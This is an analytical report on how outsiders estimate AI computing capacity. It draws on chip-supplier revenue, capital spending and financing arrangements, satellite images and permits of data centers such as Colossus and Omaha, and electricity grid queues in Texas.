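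Outsiders have had one good chance to check their estimates of Nvidia's chip shipments. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the older Hopper generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's estimates from its model were 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too low. Because a Blackwell does far more calculation than a Hopper, the two errors do not cancel out in an estimate of total compute.

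According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the model also had a bug that applied higher prices than intended to Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 sales, which lowered the estimated number of chips.

The estimate for Amazon's own chips was much less accurate. Amazon did not report their sales, so in January 2026 Epoch AI used satellite images of two large data centers, and analysts' estimates of the share of the chips held there, to estimate a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number. An outsider who knows the revenue, product mix and rough price for a supplier like Nvidia can probably get within 10–20%, but without revenue even a careful analyst can be off by nearly a factor of two.

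### Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026

TPUs fall between these cases. Google does not disclose how many it gets, but it buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that reports its revenue from AI chips. Broadcom handles the physical design and orders production from the manufacturer TSMC.

Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from TPUs, then estimates the price of each chip from its production cost. It adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and supporting parts, which is $4,600–5,500 for an Ironwood TPU. Broadcom's gross margin on these chips is probably about 60%, so Epoch AI divides the cost by 0.4 to get the price, with a median estimate of about $12,000. Other analysts have estimated $8,000 and $13,000. To account for these uncertainties, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different values for each input and reports the spread of the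 results.

Venkat Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. A reader can roughly reproduce this number:

- Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its fiscal third quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.
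- The investor site TIKR puts the share of custom AI processors at 73%, or $12.2 billion. The rest is mostly networking.
- The bank HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026, which gives $9.5 billion.
- At $12,000 each, this is about 790,000 chips.

The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI's price range, $9,800–14,700, would give 650,000 to 970,000 chips. Broadcom's fiscal quarter also ended around the beginning of August, so two of the three months from July to September fall in its next quarter, for which it forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue. Weighting the two quarters by month would raise the estimate to about 950,000.

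Chip shipments grew by 65% in the third quarter, but their total compute doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. This implies that the second quarter's shipments were about 485,000 chips, with a total compute of 1 million H100-equivalents. The average per chip therefore rose by 21%, from 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, which accounts for the rest of the doubling. Somala and You attribute this rise to a shift towards more powerful chips. An Ironwood counts as only about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so some of the third-quarter shipments may already have been newer chips, although rounding could also explain the higher average. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the next generation's TPU 8i during its third quarter.

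If TPU compute doubles in a single quarter, the jump may reflect the product cycle rather than a trend. TPU production tends to switch quickly from one chip to the next, while Nvidia's customers move to a new generation over several quarters. Four such doublings in a row would be a 16-fold increase in a year, far above the growth of the chip market as a whole.

TPU shipments are also no longer a good measure of Google's own capacity. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* reports that Google has begun selling TPUs for use outside its cloud, and that its TPU clients include Apple, Meta and Oracle. Bloomberg Intelligence expects these sales to grow from an estimated $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028, including related hardware and software. Alphabet told investors that it was building up inventory for these sales in the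 third quarter. Companies record chips they buy for resale as inventory rather than capex, so Google's capex will increasingly diverge from its chip purchases.

Orders give an earlier but much less certain signal. Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* quotes the supply chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who estimates that 8–9 million TPUs will ship in 2027 and 14–15 million in 2028. That would be more than 2 million chips a quarter in 2027, over two and a half times the recent rate. Kuo also expects OpenAI to seek about 12 million TPUs, and Anthropic about 14 million, across 2028 and 2029. None of the companies has confirmed these numbers, and customers can change or cancel plans that far ahead.

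### What a unit of compute can do

Counting compute in H100-equivalents works well for training, where calculation speed is usually the limit. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is less accurate for other work, because chips also differ in how much memory they have and how fast they can access it.

Agents depend heavily on memory. An agent in the middle of a long programming task may have hundreds of thousands of tokens of code and notes in memory, and the chip has to reread much of this for each new piece of output. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. It estimates how many agents' requests a chip can serve at once, assuming each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process.

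According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the combined peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but their capacity for inference by agents grew 4.6-fold. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the second figure, reflecting uncertainty about how many chips of each kind suppliers had shipped.

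Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In Li's model, a GB300 can handle eight times as much of this work as an H200, a much larger advantage than it has in 8-bit operations. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for running agents.

The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI ran a real model, Kimi K3, on a GB300, the chip reached only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate would stay the same if all chips fell short by half, but the 4.6 figure would be too high if the newest chips fell further short than older ones because programmers have had less time to adapt to them.

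The choice of measure matters for research because the previous section's production function counts research agents, but not experiments, as labor. The year's new hardware added about 1.8 times as much to the number of agents a developer could run as to the number of training experiments, without any change in how developers divided their chips. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a developer can't get both increases in full from the same chips. But if labor and compute are good substitutes in research, the 2.6-fold figure understates what the new chips could contribute.

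Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. Each chip in Nvidia's next generation should provide about 2.2 times as much of this capacity as a GB300, which itself provides eight times as much as an H200.

### What capital spending leaves out or moves

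In the first nine months of 2026, the four hyperscalers spent almost all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations on property and equipment. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after such purchases. Companies with so little cash left over have good reasons to let someone else own the buildings and chips, and the capacity then appears elsewhere in the accounts.

| Arrangement | In the user's capex? | Where outsiders can find it |
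|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | Yes | Capex and the supplier's revenue |
| Finance lease | Only under some definitions | Lease figures in the accounts |
| Signed lease that has not begun | No | Notes on future obligations |
| Purchase commitment | No, until delivery and payment | Notes on future obligations |
| Rented cloud capacity | No | The cloud company's capex |
| Separate financing company | Usually at most a part | The financing company's debt and its partners' filings |

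Commitments not counted in capex can be larger than capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. These agreements also cover energy and inventory and run for several years, so their quarterly growth is more useful than the total, provided the mix of contracts does not change much.

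Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana shows how a company can have a huge site built with little effect on its capex. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns only 20% of this project and of another in Texas. The two should cost $41 billion together. Meta has promised to invest $8.2 billion, and outside investors provide the other $32.8 billion, nearly as much as Meta's capex for the third quarter. Meta will lease the finished buildings, from 2028 in Texas and from 2029 in Louisiana.

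During construction, most of the money therefore does not enter Meta's capex. Even the 20% might not, because Meta could report it as an investment in another company rather than as capital spending, and Fitzgerald does not know which it will do. An observer who relied on capex would underestimate Meta's plans now and see the rent only years later, too late to be an early sign of the decision to build. If Meta pays for the servers itself, they would still appear in its capex when they arrive, so capex would understate the buildings more than the compute.

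Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how a separate company owns the chips that Anthropic uses. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction. It buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If the payments stop, Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt.

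Google designed these chips but will not own them, and Anthropic did not have to buy them. The four hyperscalers' combined capex excludes the chips, but Broadcom's revenue includes them. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the series would cost nearly $700 billion, close to what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

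Anthropic's TPUs also show that the accounting for a chip can depend on how it is supplied. The Next Web describes an agreement for up to a million chips in which Broadcom would deliver 400,000 in finished racks and Google would rent out the other 600,000 through its cloud. Google's capex should include the rented chips but not the delivered ones, even though Anthropic could run the same experiment on either.

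### Reading a customer's spending in someone else's accounts

Spending that an arrangement removes from one company's accounts usually appears in another's, and the second company may have to disclose more. SpaceX disclosed its contract to provide computing capacity to Anthropic in the prospectus it published for investors before going public in June 2026. Anthropic was still private and did not have to publish such a document.

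A contract that is small for the customer can be vital for the supplier, which then has to explain it to its own investors. Epoch AI used such disclosures to identify five data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic. Separate project companies had borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the five sites, which will have 1.43 gigawatts of IT power in total. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which sponsor three of the sites, are listed companies much smaller than Anthropic. The disclosures for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, for example, show a planned capacity of 378 megawatts, $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75% interest, and an initial ten-year lease that starts as TeraWulf delivers each building.

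Lenders release the money for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If outsiders can see the payments, they can track the chips' installation much more closely than through an annual spending plan.

The main risk is counting the same capacity more than once. One group of TPUs can appear as Broadcom's revenue, AI XPV Platform's debt and Anthropic's lease payments, while the building that houses them appears as a developer's construction loan and as Fluidstack's rent. An observer has to count at only one point in the chain, and the chip supplier's revenue is usually the safest choice because the supplier sells each chip only once.

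Headline contract values are the least suitable figures to convert into computing capacity. *AI 算力需求再升級 ODM 四雄營運添柴火*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, counts seven disclosed agreements for compute and infrastructure, worth a total of $637 billion to Anthropic's suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the contracts would last about 16 years, so most of the $637 billion is for capacity that Anthropic expects to need later and that, in many cases, its suppliers have not yet built.

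## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Satellite images can help show when a particular data center building starts running, which contracts and company accounts rarely do. Analysts at Epoch AI count the cooling equipment outside a data center and estimate how much heat it can remove. From that, they estimate the electrical power of the computers and the number of chips. Where they can, they check the result against permits and company statements.

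### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report, another database or social media. If its analysts know only the county, they search free satellite images by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

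A data center can look like a warehouse from above, so analysts look for three features together. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls, and a substation connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

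The guide divides construction into stages that run from site clearing through foundations, steel frame and roof to cooling equipment and commissioning. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters wide, are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Identifying generators and substations takes a resolution of about 50 centimeters, and counting the fans on a cooling unit takes 30 centimeters or better. An image that sharp can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, so even the largest sites in Epoch AI's database often have only five or so high-resolution images.

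Builders' announcements can be a poor substitute for satellite images and permits. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished 18 days before the announcement, and that the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase. But its opening date had also changed. It first promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish only an initial phase, in December 2026.

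Analysts have to infer when a finished building starts running. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) dates the start of operations in the first building at that Nebraska site to April 2024, because the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it for five. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) cites better evidence from a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia: water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and colored fringes on the fans. A satellite records the colors of an image at slightly different moments, so spinning blades can leave these fringes. A roof alone doesn't show that a building is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) excluded four roofed buildings in Texas from the site's capacity because workers were still fitting them out.

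### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw for long. Epoch AI has a statistical model that predicts how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Analysts based the model on manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. They then calculate:

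IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power capacity of the whole site divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

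According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit may remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. But analysts had tuned the model on these same cases, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value is therefore usually between about 70 and 140 MW.

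One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate. But Epoch AI lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building at the site, and normal overhead is far too small to explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers. An observer who assumed that IT power matched cooling capacity would have overestimated the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

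Analysts also have to identify the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers.

### Colossus 2, from image to H100-equivalents

If analysts know which chips a site holds and how many, they can skip the cooling model and multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment. This method is more reliable, but companies seldom publish the numbers. SpaceX published them for Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, so analysts can compare the two methods there.

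Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 8, 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX's prospectus later described the first group of chips at the site as about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. The table shows the full calculation from each starting point. It treats the 200 MW as IT power, and both columns use 2.18 kW per chip, a value derived from the prospectus.

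| Step | Starting from the chillers | Starting from the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | about 200 MW | 210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW |
| Chips | 200 MW ÷ 2.18 kW = 92,000 | 110,000 |
| H100-equivalents, at 2.53 per chip | 232,000 | 278,000 |
| Cost, at $38 million per MW | $7.6 billion | $9.1 billion |

Epoch AI's published figures match the right-hand column. An estimate based on the chillers alone would have been 16% too low, well within the stated error. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had counted 119 chillers by August 22, 2025, and judged that they could support roughly 110,000 GB200s, the same number the prospectus later gave.

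### The chips inside

The left-hand column still depended on knowing that the chips were GB200s. For most sites, Epoch AI has to infer the chip type from estimates of what the owner was buying, assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. This assumption can matter much more than the cooling estimate. At Google's Omaha site, for example, Epoch AI gives all five buildings the same IT power, so the differences in computing capacity come from the chips it expects in each. The figures below are the increases as each building opens.

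| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

If Google replaced the chips in the first building with those Epoch AI expects in the fifth, and used the same amount of power, the site would gain about 360,000 H100-equivalents without adding any cooling fans. Satellite images would not show the upgrade, so an observer would have to look for evidence of it in a supplier's revenue.

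The same effect appears in the records for the largest single site. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3-fold growth a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold). Most of the difference comes from chips that do more calculation per watt, and satellite images cannot show that gain in efficiency.

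In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists replies in a guide that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. It cites Epoch AI's calculations of roughly 200–500 MW for the first Colossus data center, against a published figure of 300 MW. The guide's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the guide is not an independent test of the method. The Federation also doubts that analysts could find many large data centers from images without some idea of where to look.

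### Permits and thermal images

In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. Epoch AI can learn the number of generators and the capacity of each from the permit. Operators often size them to carry the site's full load, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup, so generator capacity could understate their load. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Building permits and similar documents can show what a company intends to build before there is anything to photograph.

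The plans described in permits can change. Construction of the second phase at Fairwater Wisconsin paused in January 2025, which was visible in satellite images but not in the original plans. Analysts get the best estimates by combining sources. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, based on evidence such as the chips, cooling equipment and reported capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and analysts settled on 147 MW.

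Thermal images can help show whether a finished site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal cameras on drones for this. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin miner's data center in Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) says the image shows activity in near real time, but that claim comes from SatVu, which sells such images. At that resolution, each large fan in Omaha would be only one or two pixels wide. Heat from cooling equipment could distinguish a busy site from an empty one, but using it to estimate power use in megawatts would be harder. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a topic for future research.

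### Colossus and its turbines

xAI built the first Colossus data center in Memphis unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. By September 2, 131 days later, the data center had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe the 122-day project as construction from scratch, but xAI had converted a former Electrolux building. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18–30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. Colossus is therefore a better guide to how fast a company can fill an existing building than to how fast it can put up a new one.

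xAI also brought its own power supply. According to Cleanview, which has studied satellite images of the site, the data center started up four months after the first mobile generators arrived. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. By April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35. The flight was for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and the group appealed against the permit. An image from October 19 shows 12 turbines.

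The Federation of American Scientists calls the 35 turbines a clear violation. The photographs are strong evidence of how many turbines were on the site, but they can't show how many ran at once or which needed a permit. Likewise, the October image shows that xAI was within the limit on one day, but it does not prove the longer-term compliance that the guide infers from it.

xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Anyone who searched only Tennessee's permits would have missed them.

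### Checks and corrections

Later disclosures have mostly supported Epoch AI's power estimates for sites that were already running. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent Colossus 1, it said the site had more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI had estimated 340 MW and about 230,000 chips. This was an easy test, because Elon Musk had already published a breakdown of the chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated from the prospectus that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the turbines were about 850 MW and about 900 MW, so the three methods agreed to within roughly 10%.

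Epoch AI's estimates can also change when the installed chips stay the same. In September 2025 it lowered its estimate of Colossus 1's computing capacity by about a quarter, because xAI had removed some chillers before the new cooling towers had a full power supply. It restored the earlier figure in November, and the chips may have stayed in the building throughout.

Forecasts are less reliable than estimates of what already exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling. In early April, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 490 MW, or nearly 700 MW for the whole facility at its usual 1.4 ratio of total to IT power. The site probably passed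 1 GW between then and mid-June, about two to four months late.

The largest corrections have come from changed assumptions about which chips a site holds. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) cut the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, or 45%, while the power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Analysts had replaced most of the Huawei chips in their estimate with other, mainly weaker ones. Epoch AI has also raised its estimate for the first two Omaha buildings, from 65,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 to 88,000 now.

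Such revisions can look like construction to someone who reads only the totals. Between October 28 and November 1, 2026, the estimate for Stargate Abilene doubled from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI labeled the first half of the increase a revision and the second half construction progress.

### What the database covers

In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In late November, the database listed 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. A year earlier, it had covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the compute that suppliers had delivered worldwide. Its total therefore grew partly because analysts found more data centers, so tracking a fixed set of sites is a better way to measure the pace of construction.

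The database would have gaps even if no company tried to hide a site. It leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, and planned ones where construction has not begun. The threshold for inclusion is roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size, and lower outside the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find but may add up to a lot of compute. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Coverage also depends on local governments, many of which do not put permits online.

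Errors at individual sites matter less for the total. If the errors at 96 sites of similar size were independent, they would largely cancel, and the estimate of combined IT power would be within about 4% of the true value 80% of the time. The real error must be larger, because a few sites are much bigger than the rest and some mistakes affect many sites at once. For example, a wrong assumption about which chips Google installs would bias the estimated computing capacity of all its data centers in the same direction.

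### Capacity and activity

Capacity figures describe how much power a site can draw. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of that because of idle time and maintenance. Across the database, the difference between 60% and 80% is about 3 GW, more than its three largest sites could draw together. Analysts can count the fans on a cooling tower in an ordinary image but can't measure their speed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also notes that operators can divide a data center among many jobs and users, so the whole site does not necessarily work on a single training run.

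A developer could raise its average use from 60% to 80% of capacity, an increase of a third, without building anything. A thermal camera might detect the extra heat, but it could not detect a switch from serving customers to doing research at the same power.

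## Reading electricity contracts, grid requests and power use

An observer needs figures from the electricity system to learn how much power a data center uses, rather than how much it could use. Four of these figures are easy to confuse. Power requested is the amount a developer asks a grid operator to supply. Power contracted is the amount the developer has agreed to pay for, and capacity built is the amount the finished site can draw. These three are rates, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Energy consumed is a total over time, so a site that draws 1 GW for an hour consumes 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh).

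Suppose a developer needs 300 MW for one customer. It doesn't know which site will get a connection first, so it asks for 300 MW at each of three sites. It then signs a contract for one of them, completes 200 MW in the first phase, and uses 70% of that on average.

| Figure | In the example | Where outsiders might find it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power requested | 900 MW | Totals for the grid operator's queue | Duplicate and speculative requests |
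| Power contracted | 300 MW | Utility filings, company disclosures | The customer may start late or use less |
| Capacity built | 200 MW | Satellite images, permits | Idle time, spare equipment |
| Energy consumed | about 1,200 GWh a year | The utility's meter, if anyone publishes the readings | Includes cooling, can omit on-site power |

An observer who mistook the requests for consumption would overstate the developer's average use more than sixfold.

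Contracts are better evidence of a plan than requests because they commit the customer to pay. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements in March 2023 to study an expected 30 GW of extra demand. When it resumed in July 2025, its new terms required data centers to pay for at least 85% of their requested capacity for 12 years. A customer that signs up for 300 MW pays for 255 MW even if it never installs a chip, so the utility's income from data centers is a poor guide to how much electricity they use.

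### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, told the Texas Senate in July 2026 that large users had requested 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. That is more than five times the grid's record demand of 91 GW, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Requests had totaled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025.

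Developers could not build all the data centers in the queue, which add up to about 427 GW. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, AI data centers of that size would cost about $16 trillion, some 22 times what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that both ERCOT and data center companies expect many of the more than 1,800 projects to fail because they lack financing or a committed tenant.

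Developers have reasons to ask for more power than they need. Connections can take years, so an early place in the queue is valuable, and a developer that applies at several sites can build wherever it gets power first. Applying has also been cheap compared with building. To enter ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt project, that is $50 million, or about 0.13% of the cost of an AI data center that size.

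A Texas law from June 2025 is meant to filter out weak requests. Before ERCOT studies a project of 75 MW or more, the developer has to commit money, show that it controls the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas. It does not have to disclose requests in other states, so adding up different states' queues could still count the same project twice.

Other estimates for Texas are much lower than the queue. Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BNEF expected the state's audit to delay 49.8 GW of data centers. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the advocacy newsletter Life:Powered, cites figures from the property company Cushman & Wakefield for data centers operating, under construction or planned. The estimates use different definitions, so the table shows only rough proportions.

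| Texas, 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| All requests in the queue | 474 |
| Requests eligible for Batch Zero | about 200 |
| Data center load that BNEF expected the audit to delay | 49.8 |
| Data centers planned | about 29 |
| Data centers under construction | 4.7 |
| Data centers operating | 3.4 |

Cushman & Wakefield's three categories add up to 37 GW, less than a tenth of what data centers have requested.

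Governor Greg Abbott ordered the audit on August 3, 2026, and paused new data center connections until it was complete. ERCOT first planned to check 250 to 300 projects. By mid-September it was surveying more than 400 (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). It was also checking whether large projects were ready to build (Weber, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). Developers have to disclose their owners, expected peak and annual power use, and any on-site generation, so ERCOT will hold much of the information an observer of AI companies would want.

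The public will probably see little of what ERCOT's audit collects. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93% of 465 projects had answered by November 5. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the share had reached 95% by December 3, but that the developers of only six projects were willing to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. Some developers did not want to reveal exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county. It planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present the results to regulators on December 17. In early December, outsiders knew how many developers had responded, but not how many requests were duplicates or lacked financing.

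Queues elsewhere may also become more realistic. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes new rules that six other regional grid operators have proposed for large users, such as requiring deposits and proof that a project is ready. If the rules work, weak projects will drop out and queues will shrink, which an observer who tracked only the totals could mistake for a slowdown in construction.

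### Data centers with their own power plants

Grid figures can miss data centers with behind-the-meter generation. Michael Thomas, chief executive of Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, identified 59 such data centers in the United States. In *Bypassing the Grid*, he puts their planned generation at about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all the planned US data center capacity that Cleanview knows of.

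Thomas found the plants by reading hundreds of permits, utility filings, investor reports and press releases. Air-quality permits were especially useful because they often list turbine models, and they also show backup generators. A plant's total capacity can be calculated from its equipment. For example, 813 generators of 450 kW each will supply 366 MW at Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas. Thomas then used satellite images to check which plants were under construction.

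| Status of on-site power, mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

Announcements are therefore nearly as unreliable here as grid requests are in Texas. The two Colossus sites account for three quarters of the operating capacity, and Stargate Abilene for most of the rest. Thomas expects the total to reach about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. The range is wide partly because permitting can delay a project long after its customer has signed. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft but has struggled to get a permit for the 400 MW gas plant that most of the deliveries depend on.

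The amount of capacity "under construction" also depends on the definition. Thomas counts 1.1 GW when he looks at the power plants, but 7.8 GW when he includes sites where construction has visibly started only on the data center.

On-site generation and grid requests overlap, so an observer cannot simply add them. The turbines at Stargate Abilene let the site start large training runs before its full grid connection was ready. Once the connection is complete, counting both would overstate what the site can use. Operators also install spare generators, so the capacity on a permit is higher than the load.

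Some sites do not appear in the grid's records. Meta's El Paso generators will run separately from the grid for their first five years, and El Paso is outside ERCOT's territory. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests that either condition might exempt a project from the Texas audit.

Permits are an uneven substitute because states can change the rules. Texas stopped reviewing environmental permits for data centers in September 2026, on the governor's orders, and resumed in November. An observer counting new permits would have seen a drop unrelated to demand for AI. Since 2025, Ohio has offered on-site power plants a 45-day approval process without public notice or a hearing, so outsiders are less likely to learn about a project early.

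### From gigawatts to computing capacity

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years as electrical power. Epoch AI has converted the figures to H100-equivalents, so we can calculate how much computing capacity OpenAI got from each gigawatt.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents (estimate) | H100-equivalents per GW | Power per H100-equivalent |
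|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515,000 | 1,940 W |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643,000 | 1,550 W |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917,000 | 1,090 W |

Over two years, power rose 9.5-fold and compute about 17-fold. Newer chips raised compute per gigawatt about 1.8-fold. An observer still using the 2023 ratio would have estimated 980,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, which is 44% too low.

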